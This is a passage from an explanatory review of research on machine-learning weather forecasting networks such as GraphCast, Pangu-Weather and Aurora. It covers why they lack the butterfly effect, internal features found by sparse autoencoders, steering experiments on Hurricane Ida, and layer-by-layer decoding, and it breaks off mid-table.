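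Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect, the backward skill and the forward skill to the coarse-graining of the training data. Coarse-graining means removing small or fast variations, or whole variables. ERA5 is already coarse-grained because its grid cells are about 30 kilometres wide, and developers coarse-grain it further when they choose a few dozen or a few hundred variables and a time step of several hours.

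A network that receives only X cannot determine the current values of Y. To keep its errors small, it has to learn how X behaves on average in each situation, including the average effect of the fast variables. If this effect varies around its average with variance σ², a network that always uses the average has an expected squared error of σ². A network that tracks each fast variable does better at first, but its small errors grow so quickly that its fast variables are soon unrelated to the real ones. The predicted and actual effects then vary independently around the same average, so the expected squared error is 2σ². These errors pass into the slow variables at every step.

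On this account, a network trained on ERA5 learns how thunderstorms affect the surrounding flow on average, without simulating the individual storms whose errors would spoil the forecast. Physics-based models use averages too, but experts have to write the formulas for them, and those formulas are a leading source of error. Refining the grid to depend less on the formulas usually improves the forecast, but with diminishing returns, partly because each newly resolved scale adds its own fast-growing errors.

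Complete physics hurts forecast accuracy when the starting state or the forecasting rule is slightly wrong, as both always are in practice. If both were exact, a forecast with complete physics would be perfect.

### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on a real forecasting model, Pangu-Weather. It has four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, all trained on the same 39 years of ERA5 data. Normally the 24-hour network advances the forecast by whole days and the others fill in the hours between. The researchers ran each network continuously on its own, from starting dates once a month in 2020 and 2021. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour step and 2.0 days with the 1-hour step. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour network but quickly in the 1-hour network, where smaller errors grew faster and errors spread from small scales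 to large ones.

The coarse-graining account predicts this, because hourly data include fast changes that daily data skip. But the experiment also changed the number of passes through the network. A ten-day forecast takes 10 passes through the 24-hour network and 240 through the 1-hour one, and every pass adds error. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) had trained the longer-step networks in *Pangu-Weather* for this reason.

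Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, express the build-up of error as

error now ≈ (A + B) × previous error + new error

A is the amplification that the real atmosphere would produce, B is the extra amplification caused by the network's own faults, and the new error is the error the network would make even with a perfect input. They also trained a classifier to distinguish a network's one-step forecasts from real ERA5 states, and it was almost always right, even though the two looked the same to an expert. From its second step onwards, a network therefore works on inputs unlike those it trained on, so errors can accumulate even if it has no butterfly effect.

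Other experiments suggest that the number of steps matters a great deal. In *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting*, Levang, Bartolić and colleagues (2026) built GEM-3, a single network that can take steps of any length from 1 to 24 hours. With short steps, its forecasts were slightly better at first but lost accuracy faster. With longer steps, they stayed stable much further ahead. The researchers attribute the difference to accumulated error. Training on a mixture of step lengths also made long forecasts more stable than training on one. *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026) reports the same pattern for networks that imitate simulations of plasma in space. Those with longer steps accumulated less error, even though they had fewer training examples and the same number of training updates.

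Training can make a network more tolerant of its own errors. GraphCast's designers trained it on forecasts of up to 12 successive steps. *GraphCast* explains that this favours long forecasts over short ones. Pangu-Weather's networks were trained only on single steps, so the 1-hour version, which needs the most steps to cover a given period, was unusually vulnerable to accumulating errors.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* has no Pangu-Weather experiment that changes the data while keeping the number of steps fixed. The drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days therefore can't show how much accuracy the network gained from coarse data. The fast separation of nearby forecasts is harder to blame on accumulated error. Two runs of the same network from almost the same state make almost the same new errors, so when one subtracts Cai and Lin's equation for one run from that for the other, the new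 errors cancel:

difference now ≈ (A + B) × previous difference

The growth must come from amplification, either learned from the atmosphere or spurious. There are signs that it is spurious. The 1-hour network's forecasts came to differ at the smallest scales by more than is physically possible, and the early growth did not reliably occur where it was raining. The network could also become unstable near the poles, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues left out latitudes above 60 degrees when they measured the growth. They acknowledge that separating such instabilities from learned dynamics needs further study, and call the growth only "butterfly-like". They did rule out the rounding noise that had misled earlier tests, because identical starting states gave identical forecasts at the precision they used.

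The Lorenz 96 experiment includes the missing control. The network trained on slow variables with 1-step jumps took as many steps as the one trained on complete data, yet its errors grew at about a ninth of the rate. Adding the fast variables therefore produces the butterfly effect in that system, while extra steps alone do not.

The sevenfold loss of accuracy is less secure. After one step, the complete-data network's error in X was already six to seven times that of the slow-only network with the same step size. The complete data contain everything in the slow-only data and more, so missing physics can't be the reason, and an ideal network would do at least as well. But this network had to predict 264 numbers instead of 8, with hidden layers of the same size, and evidently learned the task less precisely. Some of the sevenfold difference may therefore come from the difficulty of learning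 the fast variables rather than from the way their errors grow.

### Explanations from the training score and the data

Selz and Craig explain the missing butterfly effect differently. All the networks they tested were trained on analyses or reanalyses, whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the experiment. Most were also trained to minimise average error, which leads a network to predict an average of the possible outcomes, and a tiny change to the input hardly alters that average.

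NeuralGCM fits this explanation well. It has a physics-based core and a 1-hour time step, yet without rounding noise its tiny errors grew slowly. Its designers trained it on five-day forecasts scored against ERA5, and Selz and Craig think its learned part adjusted the core to improve that score. NeuralGCM is also evidence that a short time step is not enough to reproduce the butterfly effect, although its grid is about three times coarser than Pangu-Weather's.

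Hassanzadeh and colleagues dispute both parts of the explanation. On the score, they point out that the networks trained on complete Lorenz 96 data minimised squared error and still had the butterfly effect, while GenCast lacks it despite producing sharp forecasts instead of averages. On the data, they trained networks on the output of PlaSim, a simplified climate model, which has no measurement error because it involves no observations. These networks lacked the butterfly effect even though PlaSim has it.

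The PlaSim result shows that errors in reanalysis are not needed to remove the butterfly effect. The argument about the score is weaker, because minimising squared error leads to averaging only when the input leaves something undetermined, and in Lorenz 96 the complete data fully determine the next state. The two explanations have more in common than the dispute suggests, since in both the network averages over what its input leaves undetermined, whether because of measurement error or missing small scales. ERA5 has both problems, and no experiment on it has yet separated their effects.

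### The right physics to compare with

These findings do not explain why networks beat ECMWF's models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the networks' accuracy surprising relative to old estimates of how much data such forecasting would need, one of which was 10³⁰ years of weather records. They say that a comparison with physics-based models would depend on the quality of those models' approximate formulas. If the butterfly effect is negligible at today's level of measurement error, leaving it out can't explain much of the networks' lead. A better estimate of the average effect of small scales is a more likely reason, though none of these experiments measured it.

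The findings do change how researchers should check an interpretation. A network that has learned averages should disagree with the textbook equations in certain places, and the size of the disagreement can be large. Suppose that the wind is 5 metres per second in one half of a grid cell and 15 in the other. The average wind is 10, and its square is 100. Many terms in the equations of motion involve such products, and what affects the cell as a whole is the average of the squares, which is

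(25 + 225) ÷ 2 = 125

A researcher might find a quantity inside a network that behaves like 125 where the textbook formula, applied to the average wind, gives 100. The 25% discrepancy would not be a good reason to reject the interpretation, because the network is right about the cell. The correct comparison is with the law for averages, which gives 125.

Nobody has written down that law for most of the atmosphere. Work by Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig in the 1960s and 1970s gives its general form. When one removes the fast variables from a set of equations, the equations for the slow ones gain a dependence on the system's recent past and a term that behaves like random noise. The theory does not supply usable formulas for either in real weather. Experts have only approximations, such as the parameterisations for convection, and a network may have learned better ones. The hypothesis that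 networks hold a new representation of physics could then mean only that they have learned a law for averages that follows from the known equations but that no one has derived.

Averaging preserves geostrophic balance and conservation of mass, so a forecast that breaks either is wrong even if it is an average. Disagreements over processes such as convection and error growth are harder to judge, because averaging changes the laws that describe them. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models on error growth because the networks give conflicting results and are physically inconsistent, though they acknowledge that Vonich and Hakim take a different view. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that a network that disagrees with a simulation is not necessarily wrong, since knowledge of error growth comes largely from simulations that have their own shortcomings.

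But if researchers could blame any mismatch on an unknown law, no check would count against an interpretation. They can avoid this by working out the averaged law where possible. In Lorenz 96, they can compute the average effect of the fast variables for each value of X and compare it with what a slow-only network has learned. For the atmosphere, they could average the output of a simulation fine enough to resolve thunderstorms. This check would be weaker than one against conservation of mass, because it would depend on how well the simulation represents real storms.

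## Claims that internal features stand for weather systems

Several groups have searched forecasting networks for internal features that represent recognisable weather, and compared those features with storm catalogues, ice records and physical laws. Most of this work concerns tropical cyclones. Observers record each storm's location, and meteorologists understand the balance of forces around it well, so it is harder to explain a mismatch by an unknown law governing averages.

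### Finding a cyclone feature

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for a single six-hour step from every ERA5 state over about 40 years and saved the hidden states after the eighth of its 16 rounds of message passing. This gave them 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each list, h, from a dictionary of 4,096 directions:

h ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆,  with at most 32 of the α's different from zero

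Here b is a constant list of 512 numbers, each w is a feature's direction, and each α is that feature's activation at the node. The autoencoder computes the activations as

α = Top₃₂[E(h − b)]

E is a table of numbers that turns 512 values into 4,096, and Top₃₂ keeps the 32 largest and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts E, b and the w's until the rebuilt lists are as close as possible to the originals. Every w has length 1, so a larger α always means the node contains more of that direction.

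Nothing in this procedure mentions cyclones. To find out whether any feature matched them, MacMillan and Ouellette used crowdsourced maps of cyclones from 2019 to 2021. For each feature they trained a probe that converts the activation at a node into the probability that the node lies inside a cyclone. They scored the probes by F1, which combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

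A perfect probe has an F1 score of 1. Accuracy would be uninformative because only about one node in 10,000 lay inside a cyclone, or roughly four of GraphCast's 40,962 nodes at any moment. A probe that never predicted a cyclone would be 99.99% accurate but have an F1 score of 0.

The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48. It was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones form, and it followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019. MacMillan and Ouellette had worried that such a feature might respond to any strongly rotating air. But a score of 0.48 requires at least 32% of the nodes that the probe flagged to be in labelled cyclones. Rotating storms are common in the middle latitudes and much larger than four nodes, so a feature that responded to all of them would have produced far too many false alarms to reach that score. A feature that detected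 rotation only in the tropics could still have scored well.

The best single entry of the hidden state had an F1 of 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette describe as essentially random. That description overstates the contrast with sparse features. If 10 of 100,010 nodes were in cyclones, an entry that flagged 9 of the 10 and only 2% of the rest would produce 2,000 false alarms, and its F1 would be 0.009. Such an entry would contain a good deal of information about cyclones, though it could not pinpoint them. Sparse features have an advantage on F1 because they are zero at most nodes. A probe that used all 512 entries would be a fairer comparison.

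The storm maps therefore confirm that the feature corresponds imperfectly to tropical cyclones, but they do not show that GraphCast learned the correspondence in training. A cyclone already stands out in the input as a small area of very low pressure and strong wind, and some of that pattern may survive in any network, even an untrained one. MacMillan and Ouellette's comparison with an untrained GraphCast did not include cyclone scores. If the untrained network also scored near 0.48, the result would lose most of its interest.

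### Moisture, blocking and sea ice

The same maps also mark atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands of air that carry most of the water vapour moving towards the poles across the middle latitudes. According to *GraphCast*, they bring 30% to 65% of the yearly precipitation on the US West Coast. Meteorologists measure their strength by integrated vapour transport, the product of humidity and wind summed over height. During a strong river in February 2019, one of MacMillan and Ouellette's features followed this transport more closely than it followed the total amount of moisture. But a single entry of the hidden state reached an F1 of 0.30 on atmospheric rivers, not far below the autoencoders' scores, perhaps because moisture alone is a strong clue. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathai and colleagues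 studied atmospheric rivers in GraphCast in more detail in 2026 and found features that track a river's intensity and persist through the network's layers.

No feature scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, the third kind of event on the maps. A block is an area of high pressure that stays in place for days and diverts storms around it. Meteorologists recognise a block partly by how long it lasts, but GraphCast receives only two states six hours apart. Its hidden state may therefore represent the high pressure without its persistence, despite the low score.

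Two other features rise and fall over the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, though they stress that they have shown only a correlation. The correlation is weak evidence because sea ice varies with the season, and GraphCast receives the date, sunlight and temperature, which all indicate the season. Air just above ice is also much colder than air above open water, so a feature for very cold air over the ocean would follow the ice edge even if GraphCast inferred nothing about ice. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by examining the features in years when the ice was unusually extensive or sparse for the season, and in places where the air was cold but the water was open.

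Tempest and colleagues looked for directions with a simpler method, principal component analysis, which finds the combination of entries that varies most within a chosen region. In the small version of GraphCast, one such direction followed humidity near the ground. It was strongly active over all of Nigeria in June but only the southern half in December, matching the retreat of the humid air. The match weakened beyond about 50 degrees of latitude.

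Another direction had negative values to the west of a low-pressure trough over North America and positive values to the east, and the same pattern appeared at other troughs in the northern middle latitudes. Tempest and colleagues associate this pattern with the troughs, but there are at least two more specific interpretations. The direction might stand for the north–south wind, because air circulates anticlockwise around a northern trough, blowing from the north on its western side and from the south on its eastern side. It might also stand for the coming change in pressure, because pressure falls ahead of a trough that moves east and rises behind it.

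Data from the Southern Hemisphere could distinguish these two readings. Air circulates the other way there, so a direction's positive side would be west of a trough if the direction stood for the north–south wind, but would stay east of it if the direction stood for the change in pressure. Tempest and colleagues found weaker pairs in the south. They present all their matches as hypotheses for further study.

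### Probes of Aurora

Researchers have also reported physical concepts inside Aurora, but in several cases the concept was already in the input. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained linear probes on the hidden states Aurora produces before it starts computing a forecast. One probe distinguished land from sea with 99.89% accuracy. However, Aurora receives a map of land and sea as an input, so this result shows only that the encoder preserved that information.

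The same problem affects their other two concepts. They defined extreme heat by the temperature two metres above the ground, which Aurora receives. For the risk of thunderstorms they used the K-index:

K = (T₈₅₀ − T₅₀₀) + D₈₅₀ − (T₇₀₀ − D₇₀₀)

T is temperature, D is dew point (the temperature to which air must cool before its vapour condenses), and the subscripts give the pressure level in hectopascals. Aurora receives temperature and humidity at these levels as input, and the index is little more than a sum of them. The high scores should therefore be compared with those of a probe trained directly on the input. If that probe did as well, the high scores would not be evidence of what Aurora had learned.

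Richards and Balan also found that the probe for heat missed a larger share of cases as the threshold rose. It detected 95% of cases above the 75th percentile but only 80% above the 99th. They take this as a limit on how well Aurora represents rare extremes. It could equally be a limit of the probe, because a classifier trained on few positive cases tends to predict too few positives. All their data came from two and a half days in July 2024, so one summer weather pattern may account for much of the result.

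Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, got a weaker result for storms. For each day in 2005, they averaged the hidden states of a small version of Aurora over the United States, then looked for the main differences between days. The largest difference, which accounted for 24% of the variation, was between winter and summer. Seventeen stormy days did not form a separate group from 30 calm ones.

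This result is consistent with the cyclone feature in GraphCast, because averaging over a continent hides a storm that covers only a small part of it. Kasteleyn and Lucic also defined a storm by wind speed alone, which does not distinguish a rotating system from a gust. Because they studied so few days, their result is better evidence about their method of finding storms than about Aurora.

They also traced which parts of the input contributed most to Aurora's hidden states over Europe during the Great Storm of 1987. The method ranked the storm's centre and fronts highest. Masking the top-ranked 1% of input locations changed the pressure forecast 3.31 times as much as masking a random 1% of the North Atlantic region. This is evidence that the forecast uses those parts of the input, but not that it uses any particular internal feature. A random 1% mostly falls on quieter weather, so a comparison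 with other locations inside the storm would have been a harder test.

### One cyclone, several features

MacMillan and Ouellette identified their cyclone feature in one autoencoder. Liu and colleagues asked whether another training run would find the same feature. They trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, starting each from different random numbers, and compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They defined a storm's area as the region with winds of at least 34 knots, according to an international archive, and counted a feature as present wherever its activation was above zero.

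At layer 8, the best feature's median F1 for position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five runs. Each median covers 2,115 points in time, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier 0.48. A score near 0.5 can still mean that a feature follows a storm well, because the nodes are about 110 kilometres apart. For a storm 200 kilometres in radius, a feature of exactly the right size but displaced by one node would score only about 0.65. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the leading feature was faint while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.85 near the storm's peak and faded as the storm weakened.

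The runs differed in more than the top score. In one, the best feature scored 0.308 higher than the second-best, which looks like a single cyclone feature. In another, the gap was 0.027, which looks like two cyclone features. In a third case, the feature that best matched the storm's position differed from the one that best matched the pattern of low pressure around it. GraphCast and its hidden states were identical each time, so these differences come from the autoencoders.

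Liu and colleagues also measured how widely each property of a cyclone was spread over the dictionary. They gave each feature a share, p, of the total match with a property and calculated an effective number of features:

effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The result is 4 if four features share the match equally and 1 if a single feature accounts for all of it. In the autoencoder they studied most closely, the result was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pattern of low pressure and 703 for intensity. Position and the low-pressure pattern overlapped in a smaller group of about four features.

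The figure for intensity is probably too high. Liu and colleagues rescaled each feature's activation and each storm's strength to a range from 0 to 1 and gave credit when the two were close, so a feature that stayed near a typical value could get credit without rising and falling with the storm's strength. The figure for position also includes thousands of very weak matches, some of which may belong to features that are active over much of the tropics. The main finding does not depend on these totals, because several features in each run matched some property of the cyclones.

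The storm archive therefore supports the claim that GraphCast's hidden states contain information about where cyclones are. It counts against the stronger claim that a single direction is the variable GraphCast itself uses for a cyclone, since a new training run can divide the information differently. MacMillan and Ouellette had found that their medium-sized dictionaries did best on cyclones, and they suggest that larger ones split the cyclone feature into separate features for different regions.

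Liu and colleagues found one pattern that recurred in every part of the comparison. At each layer, they compared the activation of the best position feature with the storm's position at the time of the input and six hours later. In the first seven layers, the feature typically matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later position better. A storm moving at 5 metres per second travels 108 kilometres in six hours, about the distance between nodes, so the shift is small but measurable. This shift fits the network's task of predicting the weather six hours ahead. However, each layer had a separate autoencoder, so the comparison does not show how information about the storm passes from one layer to the next. Liu and colleagues state that their matches show that features correspond to weather systems, but that interventions would be needed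 to show that the network uses those features.

### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette had made such an intervention on forecasts of Hurricane Ida. They used GraphCast to forecast ten days from 28 August 2021, when the storm was beginning to strengthen rapidly. In each six-hour step, they paused the network after layer 8, multiplied the activation of feature 3243 by a fixed factor, and then ran the remaining layers. An autoencoder never reconstructs a hidden state exactly, so they added back the part it missed. This left the changed feature as the only cause of differences from the original forecast.

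MacMillan and Ouellette used seven factors: 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.5. The larger the factor, the lower the storm's central pressure and the stronger its winds. All but the strongest version of the storm roughly followed the original path and died away over land as usual. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

With the factor of 1.5, the storm grew to a physically unrealistic strength, possibly because the effect compounds. The stronger storm from one step becomes the input to the next, where it activates the feature more strongly, and the researchers then multiply that larger activation again. If the storm grew in proportion to the factor each time, eight steps would multiply its strength by 1.5⁸, or about 26. Friction and the limited supply of heat from the ocean restrain a real hurricane, but nothing in GraphCast restrained this one enough. The feature therefore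 cannot be multiplied by just any factor and still produce a realistic storm.

For the moderate changes, MacMillan and Ouellette checked the forecasts against three laws. The errors in conservation of mass and in hydrostatic balance stayed small throughout the storm. The third law was gradient wind balance, in which the inward pressure force on air circling a storm equals the centrifugal force, V²/r, plus the Coriolis force, fV.

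Take a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre of a storm at 20 degrees north, where f is about 0.00005 per second. The centrifugal and Coriolis forces are

50² ÷ 50,000 = 0.05  and  0.00005 × 50 = 0.0025

so the pressure force must be 0.0525 metres per second squared. Now suppose that the pressure gradient becomes 10% steeper, which raises the force to 0.0577. Solving for V gives 52.5 metres per second, an increase of only 5%. The wind grows about half as fast as the pressure force because the largest term depends on its square. If the wind rose by the full 10%, to 55 metres per second, the two forces would add up to 0.063, and the air would accelerate outwards.

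This makes the check more demanding than geostrophic balance, in which a 10% steeper gradient requires a 10% stronger wind. A network that only scaled up the whole storm pattern would pass the geostrophic check and fail this one. MacMillan and Ouellette compared the wind in each forecast with the wind its pressure gradient required. For moderate changes to the feature, the two agreed closely. In the experiments on unprecedented cyclones, FourCastNet's forecasts of Category 5 storms had failed the same check near the centre, even though nobody had altered the network's hidden states.

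The check confirms that the altered forecasts are physically plausible, but it cannot establish that the feature encodes the balance, because the eight layers after the change may have restored it. MacMillan and Ouellette cite evidence that language models can repair their internal states in this way after researchers damage them. A simpler possibility is that the later layers used a learned match between winds and pressures, since GraphCast trained on storms of many strengths and a slightly stronger Ida is within that range. Decoding the hidden states between layers could show whether the change is balanced from the start or becomes balanced in later layers.

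### Controls for the intervention

Even the claim that GraphCast uses the feature needs a comparison, since another change of the same size might also have strengthened the storm. Gu and Last supplied some of the missing controls in November 2026. They used MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder but chose two other features, which they call the convection feature (most active where air rises strongly) and the vorticity feature (most active where low-level air rotates strongly). To check the labels, they rotated the pattern of each feature's activity around the globe, which keeps its size and latitude but breaks its alignment with the weather. When no feature truly matched the weather, their procedure still labelled 2.7% of the features, so false labels should be uncommon.

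They then changed the features in forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones, using the formula

new activation = f + (s − 1) × (the part of f above its normal level)

Here f is the original activation, and the normal level comes from days without storms at the same place and season. Setting s to 0 removes the excess activation that accompanies the storm, and setting s above 1 amplifies it. Removing the excess reduced the storms' forecast deepening by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for the convection feature and 3.0 for the vorticity feature. For control features that are active about equally often across the globe, the median reduction was less than 0.1.

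The contrast is less decisive than it appears. Inside the storms, the control features were active at only about 2% of the level of the convection features, so removing their excess changed very little there. The control therefore shows that the effect requires features that are active in the storm, but not that those features must represent convection or rotation. Gu and Last tested the second point more directly by making equally large changes in random directions, but only for a group of three convection features.

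When Gu and Last amplified the features, using the best value of s for each storm, the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51% and the vorticity feature by 42%. But GraphCast predicts such storms too weak, so any change that deepens them by about the right amount will reduce the error, whatever the feature stands for. The best values were also known only in hindsight. When they chose s for each storm from the other six, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals with the convection feature, compared with 6.4 for the unmodified forecast. With the vorticity feature it was only 2.5, but a simple statistical correction, which adds the average shortfall of the other six storms, had the lowest median error at 2.3.

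These experiments provide good evidence that GraphCast's forecast of cyclone strength depends on both features, but little evidence that the features' names are right. Air rises and rotates in every strong cyclone, so a feature that stood for low pressure or heavy rain could pass the same tests. Gu and Last are careful to describe their labels as statistical associations. A better test would use the physics of each process separately. For example, amplifying a true convection feature in a cluster of tropical thunderstorms without rotation should increase rain and rising motion there before any cyclone forms.

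### Heatwaves and the growth of uncertainty

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) makes the clearest claim about another kind of weather. Cheon studied SONNY, a forecasting network with 20.5 million parameters, using an autoencoder in which each feature learns its own response curve. One feature was concentrated over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. Its pattern overlapped the area of high pressure that blocked cooler air. An ordinary autoencoder produced no comparable feature, and the nearest match was centred over the Middle East.

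Adding this feature's direction to the hidden state warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 °C on average, and by more than 3 °C in parts of France and Spain. Pressure also changed at higher levels, and it fell at the surface, as it often does over hot ground. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added.

Cheon treats this regular response as evidence that the feature measures the intensity of a heatwave. However, the intervention was in the network's last main layer, after which little remains except the conversion to temperatures and winds. A direction that this conversion turns into higher temperatures would produce nearly the same result. With so few layers left, self-repair is less of a concern than in the Ida experiment, but this experiment is also weak evidence about how SONNY forecasts a heatwave. The direction of the changes was consistent with physics, but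 Cheon did not test their size, for instance by checking whether the warmed air had thickened as much as hydrostatic balance requires.

Two further claims have weaker support. Cheon reports a feature that peaked during Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, within 3 degrees of the storm's centre. The abstract says steering experiments confirmed this, but the experiments in the paper steer only the heatwave feature, so the evidence for the typhoon feature is the location of its peak. Cheon also describes a circuit in which one early feature excites the heatwave feature and another inhibits it. The evidence is that their activations over 500 days correlate with the heatwave feature at 0.90 and −0.90, but features that followed summer and winter could produce such correlations. Because the claim is about how the network computes the heatwave feature, supporting it would require changing the early features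 and observing the effect on the later one.

In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) used the same kind of autoencoder to study where an ensemble's uncertainty comes from. Sonny-ENS produces different forecasts from one starting state by randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called dropout. The features varied most between forecasts in the tropics, but over the next three days the differences between forecasts grew fastest in the middle latitudes, by a factor of 4.2 near 50 degrees north compared with 1.5 at the equator.

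Theory predicts such a pattern. Meteorologists estimate how fast storms in the middle latitudes can grow with a formula called the Eady growth rate. Its map correlated at 0.91 with the map of diverging forecasts, which confirms that the network amplifies uncertainty in the right regions on average. The formula helped much less when Cheon tried to predict how far the spread after three days would depart from its usual pattern on a particular day. The spread after 12 hours explained 1.2% of the variation, and adding the Eady growth rate raised this to 1.6%. Adding 100 of the autoencoder's features raised it to 4.6%. The features apparently contain some information about daily uncertainty that the formula does not, but nobody has yet identified it.

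### Features tied to the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette found that some features in GraphCast are active at particular nodes of the mesh, regardless of the weather. The pattern reflects how the designers built the mesh. Only some nodes have long-range links, so it may be useful for the network to process those nodes differently. MacMillan and Ouellette called these features spurious and left open whether they harm the forecasts.

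Gu and Last tested these claims with a physical symmetry. Apart from the effects of land and sea, air obeys the same laws at every longitude, so a feature that stands for a weather pattern should move when the pattern does. They shifted the input weather east–west by five angles, from 45 to 270 degrees. Six features stayed at the same nodes every time, which rules out any claim that those six stand for a storm or another moving weather system.

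GraphCast nevertheless relies on at least one of them. Gu and Last set it to zero throughout 48-hour forecasts from six dates in 2020. The error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface rose by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature with similar coverage and a fixed pattern over land made almost no difference. Most of the mesh features that cover smaller areas also had less effect when removed.

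Researchers do not yet know what the important mesh feature does. Gu and Last suggest that it might help carry local information around the globe. In a preliminary test, they removed it while amplifying the vorticity feature. If the mesh feature carried the storm's influence outwards, the distant effects of the amplification should have weakened, but they hardly changed. The mesh feature might instead work as a constant that later layers depend on. Setting it to zero would then disrupt the forecast even if it carried no information about the weather. Replacing it with its average value at each node would test this, because that would remove only the variation and leave a constant intact.

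## Claims about how the layers build a forecast

Changing a feature can show that a forecast depends on it, but not how the network computed the feature or how later layers used it. So far, researchers have studied these computations mainly by stopping a network partway through and turning its hidden state into weather maps.

### Weather maps from unfinished hidden states

Beylich and colleagues call this method intermediate decoding. They applied it to three networks: GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. ArchesWeather has 89 million parameters and forecasts 24 hours at a time, while the other two forecast six. In all three, each layer adds a correction to the hidden state.

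Since the layers add to a running total, researchers can stop at any layer and send the current total straight to the decoder. Researchers who study language models do this and call it the logit lens. It works badly in weather networks, where the resulting maps contain impossibly large values and show traces of the network's mesh or processing windows.

There are two reasons for this. First, the running total drifts away from zero as corrections accumulate, so the decoder receives numbers unlike those it trained on. Second, nothing requires the layers to keep the same directions throughout. A direction that represents humidity after layer 3 may represent something else after layer 16, because later layers can undo any rearrangement that earlier ones make.

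Beylich and colleagues adapted a solution from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), in which Belrose and colleagues studied language models. They trained a translator for each depth:

translated state = W × hidden state + b

For GraphCast, W is a table of 512 by 512 numbers and b is a list of 512, so each translator has 262,656 adjustable numbers. The same translator applies at every node. It was trained on forecasts for all of 2020 to match the network's own final hidden state, not the true weather. The network's original decoder then turns the translated state into maps. Aurora and ArchesWeather change their grid spacing partway through, so some of their hidden states need two or three translators in a row.

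Translation reduced the error at every depth in all three networks. But a translator is a kind of probe and may supply part of the forecast itself, so a good map after layer 4 does not show that the network has already computed the forecast. If a certain pattern at layer 4 usually leads to rain at layer 16, the translator can learn to add rain to the map before any layer has computed it.

To check that the translators mostly undo a change of directions, Beylich and colleagues compared how the entries of the hidden state vary together at different depths. These patterns became much more alike after translation, though less so in ArchesWeather. Training caused some of this similarity because it pushed every translated state towards the final one. Beylich and colleagues also warn that the directions that vary most dominate the comparison, which could hide changes in directions that vary less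 but matter physically.

Intervening on the hidden state would be more informative. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes such a test for language models, called causal faithfulness, which measures whether changes to the hidden state affect the translated prediction and the network's real output in the same way. A method that reuses parts of the network's later layers did better on this test than the tuned lens. Beylich and colleagues did not test their weather translators this way.

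### A forecast before the first layer

Beylich and colleagues found that much of the forecast is available before any of the main layers has run. They skipped all of these layers, sent the encoder's output through a translator to the decoder, and compared the resulting map of predicted weather changes with the full network's map. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, the two maps correlated at 0.82 in GraphCast and 0.61 in both Aurora and ArchesWeather, averaged over 48 forecasts. Squaring these correlations shows that the shortcut accounts for about 67% of the variation in the full network's map in GraphCast and about 37% in the other two models.

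The shortcut also generally predicted the real weather better than a forecast of no change. In GraphCast, its squared error was 30% to 70% as large for most quantities. The range was 50% to 85% in Aurora and 60% to 80% in ArchesWeather. No single layer reduced the error by as much.

This is surprising because the nodes cannot exchange information without the layers. However, the encoder gathers weather from the grid points around each node and receives two successive states, which is enough to estimate how a pattern is moving. Suppose that the height at some point has risen by 24 metres in six hours, and that the surface slopes upwards to the west by 40 metres per 360 kilometres. If the pattern is moving east without changing shape, it has travelled

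24 ÷ (40 ÷ 360) = 216 kilometres

in that time, or 10 metres per second, and will probably continue at about that speed. The maps fit this explanation. They show the large waves of the middle latitudes further downstream than the most recent observed change does.

The time of day matters too. For temperature near the ground, the correlation was 0.94 in GraphCast but only about 0.45 in the other two networks. Beylich and colleagues suggest that receiving incoming sunlight as an input helps GraphCast predict the daily cycle.

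They conclude that the encoder and decoder do some of the forecasting, instead of only converting weather into hidden states and back. The evidence is less direct than this conclusion suggests, because the shortcut also includes a translator that is not part of the network. It would be useful to compare the shortcut with a linear formula trained to predict the same change directly from the weather around each node. If the formula also reached 0.82, the encoder's output would contain no more of the forecast than the raw input does.

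### Large patterns before small ones

Beylich and colleagues then decoded the hidden state after every layer into a map and subtracted each map from the next to isolate each layer's contribution. In GraphCast, the first layers changed the 500-hectopascal height by up to about 30 metres in broad patterns, and the late layers changed it by about 4 metres in much finer patterns. Some details developed over many layers, such as changes in the wind along fronts near Greenland and Iceland, which appeared early and grew stronger in several later layers.

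To measure the order of scales, they calculated the average number of waves around the globe in each contribution, giving more weight to stronger waves. Dividing the Earth's circumference by this number gives a typical wavelength:

| Network | Height at 500 hPa: encoder and decoder | Height at 500 hPa: last layer | West–east wind near the ground: encoder and decoder | West–east wind near the ground: last layer |
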